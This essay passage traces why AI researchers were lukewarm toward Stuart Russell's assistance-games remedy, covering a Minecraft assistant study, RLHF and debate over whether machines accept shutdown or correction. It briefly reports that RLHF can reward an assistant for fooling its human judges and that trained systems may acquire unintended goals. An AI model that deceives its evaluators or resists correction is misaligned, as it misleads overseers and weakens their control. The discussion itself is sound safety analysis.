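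Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant lost points for misplaced blocks and learned to build almost nothing. Their own method separates predicting what the player wants from deciding what to do. In tests with a simulated player, the pair completed about 80% of the house and the player needed 158 actions, compared with 71% and 200 actions when the player worked alone. Real players rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one example, it built the walls too high, then removed the extra blocks after seeing the player remove one.

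This is impressive evidence that uncertainty about goals can make a machine useful. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the game has no off switch and the worst the assistant can do is spoil a house. The earlier lack of a working system does not fully explain the silence either, because LeCun's planner existed only on paper when he published it in 2022, and governments have paid for Bengio's Scientist AI before anyone has shown that it works at scale.

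A second explanation is that the remedy didn't fit the way researchers build AI. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well, and Alexander, summarising MIRI's view, could find no natural place in this process for uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this was true only of systems built entirely from deep learning. He pointed to AlphaZero, a program for board games that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues later built their assistant by extending AlphaZero, which supports his reply. But most commercial assistants are language models, and *Human Compatible* has little to offer someone who already has one. Russell wrote "If that were the task, we would be toast" in the book's only paragraph on controlling a machine whose workings nobody understands, which a reader of Shah's newsletter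 quoted.

Shah, too, thought that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell expected. In that case a machine might acquire goals in training that its designers didn't intend, and a good theory of what the goal should be wouldn't prevent this. He also thought it would be extremely hard to get a complete model of how preferences produce behaviour. People might be able to correct mistakes if the machine accepted being shut down, but he wasn't sure this would be enough.

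Yet the industry adopted part of Russell's proposal. According to Shah's summary, Russell expected companies to learn people's preferences because customers would pay for assistants that understood them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT, is a version of this. One model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and engineers train the assistant to get high scores from it. The preferences come from people, as Russell wanted, but the predicted score is still a fixed objective during training.

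Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method gives an assistant no reason to remain unsure about what its users want or to ask them. It can also reward an assistant for fooling the people who judge it. Benavoli and colleagues add that the judges usually have to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them, so their choices look more erratic than their preferences are. An engineer who used the method could reasonably think the field was already learning human preferences and see no need for a new theory. This probably explains more of researchers' indifference to Russell's remedy than the lack of a demonstration does, although no one has surveyed them about their reasons.

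The word "Terminator" had some effect as well. LeCun and Zador put it in the title of the article that started the 2019 debate, and newspapers associated Russell with the robots. The argument over whether machines would kill people left little room to discuss how to design them. Russell also contributed to this by hardly mentioning his remedy on Facebook. The films don't explain why people who worked on AI safety and read the technical papers were unenthusiastic about it. Gleave wrote that the prevailing view on LessWrong was "pretty down" on assistance games because they didn't guarantee that a machine would accept correction.

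Few researchers were therefore inclined to support Russell's remedy. Those who thought ordinary engineering would keep machines under control saw no need for it, and many who feared losing control wanted a stronger guarantee.
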